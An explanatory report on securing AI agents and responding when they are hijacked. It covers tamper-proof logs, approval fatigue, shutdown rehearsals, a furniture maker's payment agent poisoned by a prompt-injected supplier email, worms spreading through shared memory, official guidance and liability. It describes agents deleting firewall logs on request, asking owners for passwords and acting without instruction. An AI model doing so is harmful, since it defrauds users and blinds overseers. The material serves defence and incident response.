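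Investigators need logs that the agent can't change. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security updates to install one and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend keeping agents in an area with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. But detailed logs can contain private emails, which makes them worth stealing.

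Having a person approve every action causes fatigue, which NIST compares to attacks in which criminals send so many login prompts that the victim finally accepts one. A hijacked agent could also use a request for input to ask its owner for a password. The owner could instead approve a plan for the whole task in advance. ASD's ACSC and its partners say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

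### Rehearsing a shutdown

An organisation that has never switched off an agent may not know what else will stop working. Saul recommends preparing a decision tree that shows which parts the organisation can isolate without interrupting its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that staff who can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than they need to.

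A useful rehearsal would include actually switching off an agent, then checking that its tokens no longer work and that no scheduled task restarts it. Staff should also practise reaching the agent's owner at night. Outsiders need an address where they can report the agent's misbehaviour.

In its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) slides, In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, claims that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. It runs exercises on such failures and promotes the guidebook as a remedy. Its judgement is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a count of organisations that have tested a shutdown.

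### Responding to a hijacked agent

Suppose a furniture maker has an agent that reads suppliers' emails, keeps notes and prepares payments. An accountant notices that the agent has changed a timber supplier's bank details.

The company should first isolate the agent by suspending its account, stopping its scheduled tasks and disconnecting its machine from the network. It should also ask the bank to hold recent payments. Staff also have to cancel the agent's token, because a thief with a copy can use it from another machine. But a coding agent's machine may carry the Hades worm, in which case staff have to remove the worm's monitor before cancelling the token. The machine should stay switched on for now, because turning it off erases anything held only in its working memory.

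Next, the company copies the agent's instructions, settings, notes, transcripts and list of add-ons as evidence before anyone cleans them. It also asks the bank and the mail provider for their records, which the agent could not have edited. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.

For example, the evidence might include an email from 3 March with false bank details and an instruction to accept later changes from the same sender, both of which the agent saved in its notes. The company would then know that a backup from April contains the false notes and that it has to check every payment since 3 March.

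Staff then remove the planted instructions. They restore the notes and settings from before 3 March and check the places where an attacker might have added more, such as hooks, skills and scheduled tasks. They also have to remove the original email from the mailbox, or the agent may read it again and save the same notes.

The company should give the agent new credentials only after that. It should cancel every token and key the agent could read, including refresh tokens, even if there is no sign that anyone copied them. It should also look for accounts or keys that the attacker created with the agent's permissions, because these may keep working after it cancels the originals. The catalogue of identities saves a lot of time here.

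Other agents may have read the false notes. If a warehouse agent shares the payment agent's memory, it could copy the wrong bank details back after the clean-up. The company should pause every agent that has received messages or notes from the hijacked one since 3 March, and clean them all before reconnecting any. Otherwise, AgentWorm could return from a single agent the company overlooked.

The company notifies the timber supplier and anyone else whose money or data may be affected. It must make its first call to the bank without waiting for the investigation. In Europe, data protection law also requires companies to report many leaks of personal data to a regulator within days.

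Before restarting the agent, the company needs to close the gap the attacker used. For example, a rule in the harness could require staff to confirm any new bank details by telephone. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) similarly includes verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. Staff could also test the fix by sending the original email to a copy of the agent in a sandbox. A blocked payment would be better evidence that the fix works than a single refusal by the agent, which is weak evidence.

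### Why reinstalling is not enough

Reinstalling an agent replaces its program files, but in most of the attacks described so far, the attacker left those files alone and changed or copied something else.

| What the attacker left or took | Does reinstalling the program fix it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Altered program files | Yes, if the new copy is clean | Reinstalling from the developer's own site |
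| Lines in AGENTS.md | No, because the file is in the workspace | Restoring a version from before the attack |
| A hook in a project's settings | No, because the project is stored separately | Cleaning every copy and branch of the project |
| A false note in a shared memory | No, because the memory may be on another machine | Deleting the note and checking the agents that read it |
| A copied token | No, because the thief still has it | Cancelling the token |

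Wiping the whole computer removes more but also destroys evidence. Restoring the workspace from a recent backup afterwards may bring back the planted instructions.

### Official guidance in late 2026

The main official documents on agent security are voluntary for private companies. The strictest advice comes from ASD's ACSC and its partners, in guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The furniture maker's payment agent is unlikely to count as low-risk. But they also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which suggests that they don't expect every organisation to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

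NIST has mostly been asking questions and building consensus. On 17 February 2026 its centre CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which does not oblige companies to do anything. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is also meant to promote the technology, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page includes "cementing U.S. dominance" among its aims.

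The work on identity began slightly earlier, on 5 February, when the agency published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). In it, the agency asked how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task. Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The announcement of his talk on 10 November still described the practical demonstration as planned. Two weeks earlier, Booth and three colleagues had published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

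The demonstration will cover agents inside companies but not outside agents from untrusted sources, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It could therefore help the furniture maker manage its own agent, but would be of little use to a website dealing with a stranger's agent.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they are meant for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines apply to tokens in general, so an organisation can use them for agents without waiting for the identity project.

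NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the only draft on it is an outline for predictive AI. The agent versions may eventually matter more than the other guidance because US federal agencies already have to use the catalogue.

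The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September, which told US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In October, NIST, with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published ten incident practices that also use the new term. They range from technical controls to public reporting and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

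These practices are not primarily about hijacking. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the furniture maker's case would fall outside the definition. It would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which older NIST guidance covers. The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know why an agent misbehaved, but staff often won't know the cause when they have to decide whether to shut an agent down. The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

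OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 experts, is organised by risk. Besides the risks already mentioned, such as goal hijacking and tool misuse, it includes poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to others. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using the list to identify the threats an organisation faces. It helps a company check whether it has overlooked a route of attack, but the company still has to decide who does what when an attack succeeds.

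### Who bears the loss?

The attacker is responsible for the theft, but victims can rarely identify the attacker or recover the money, so the loss could fall on the agent's user, the organisation that deployed it, its developer or a website that accepted its order.

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. Such a policy can establish which department is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't bind a customer or supplier who has lost money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the cause of an agent's action can be hard to trace, which makes it harder to decide who is liable.

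The argument for making users pay for losses is that they chose the agent and gave it access, and would have little reason to limit its permissions if they never paid. But users can't see white text on a white web page or inspect a model, and they may have followed the developer's instructions exactly.

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card or password within two business days. The limit does not cover payments by someone the consumer gave access to, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that an owner who gave an agent a password authorised its payments. The owner could reply that a thief initiated the payments and that the owner never gave the thief access. The Act's wording leaves room for both arguments. It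 protects only consumers, so the furniture maker couldn't rely on it.

The organisation that deploys an agent usually decides what the agent may do and benefits from its work. It can also add a spending limit or a telephone check far more easily than an outsider can. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given the passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had hijacked the chatbot, so the case doesn't settle who is liable after an attack, but it suggests that companies may not escape liability by blaming their software.

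A deployer may in turn blame the developer, who can correct an unsafe default for every customer at once. The developer will probably argue, as Amazon did in response to the reports about AgentCore, that customers should never have used the default roles for real work. Developers can also point out that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to injection, and that they don't control what access a customer grants. Software contracts often limit the developer's liability, and open-source licences usually exclude it as far as the law allows.

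The EU's revised Product Liability Directive restricts such exclusions for consumers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability just because a hacker contributed to the damage. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed personal files, not purely financial losses. A family might therefore claim the cost of recovering photos that a hijacked assistant deleted, but would need another legal basis to claim for savings that the assistant sent to a thief. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some self-hosted assistants.

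Websites have the weakest connection to most hijackings. A shop that receives a correctly signed order can't see the email that caused it. The shop is more responsible if it ignored a limit in the user's permission, or let an agent change a delivery address and spend thousands of euros without asking the customer. A site that hosts other people's comments may have unknowingly displayed the planted text, but making it pay for every hidden instruction would require it to recognise attacks that specialised filters miss.

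When a business agent is compromised, the deployer should probably bear the loss first, because it sets the agent's permissions and can insure against the loss. It should be able to recover the money from a developer whose unsafe default or unpatched flaw made the attack possible. Consumers have a stronger case for protection, since they can do less to prevent an attack and a single loss may ruin them.

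Any such division depends on showing who authorised what. If the furniture maker's agent had passed the payment to a second company's agent, each company would have only part of the record. Engineers discussed this problem at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November 2026, in an exploratory session on tracing how agents delegate tasks. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that identifying agents also affects the people they act for. A record detailed enough to settle a payment dispute could also reveal what the agent's owner buys, reads and asks for.
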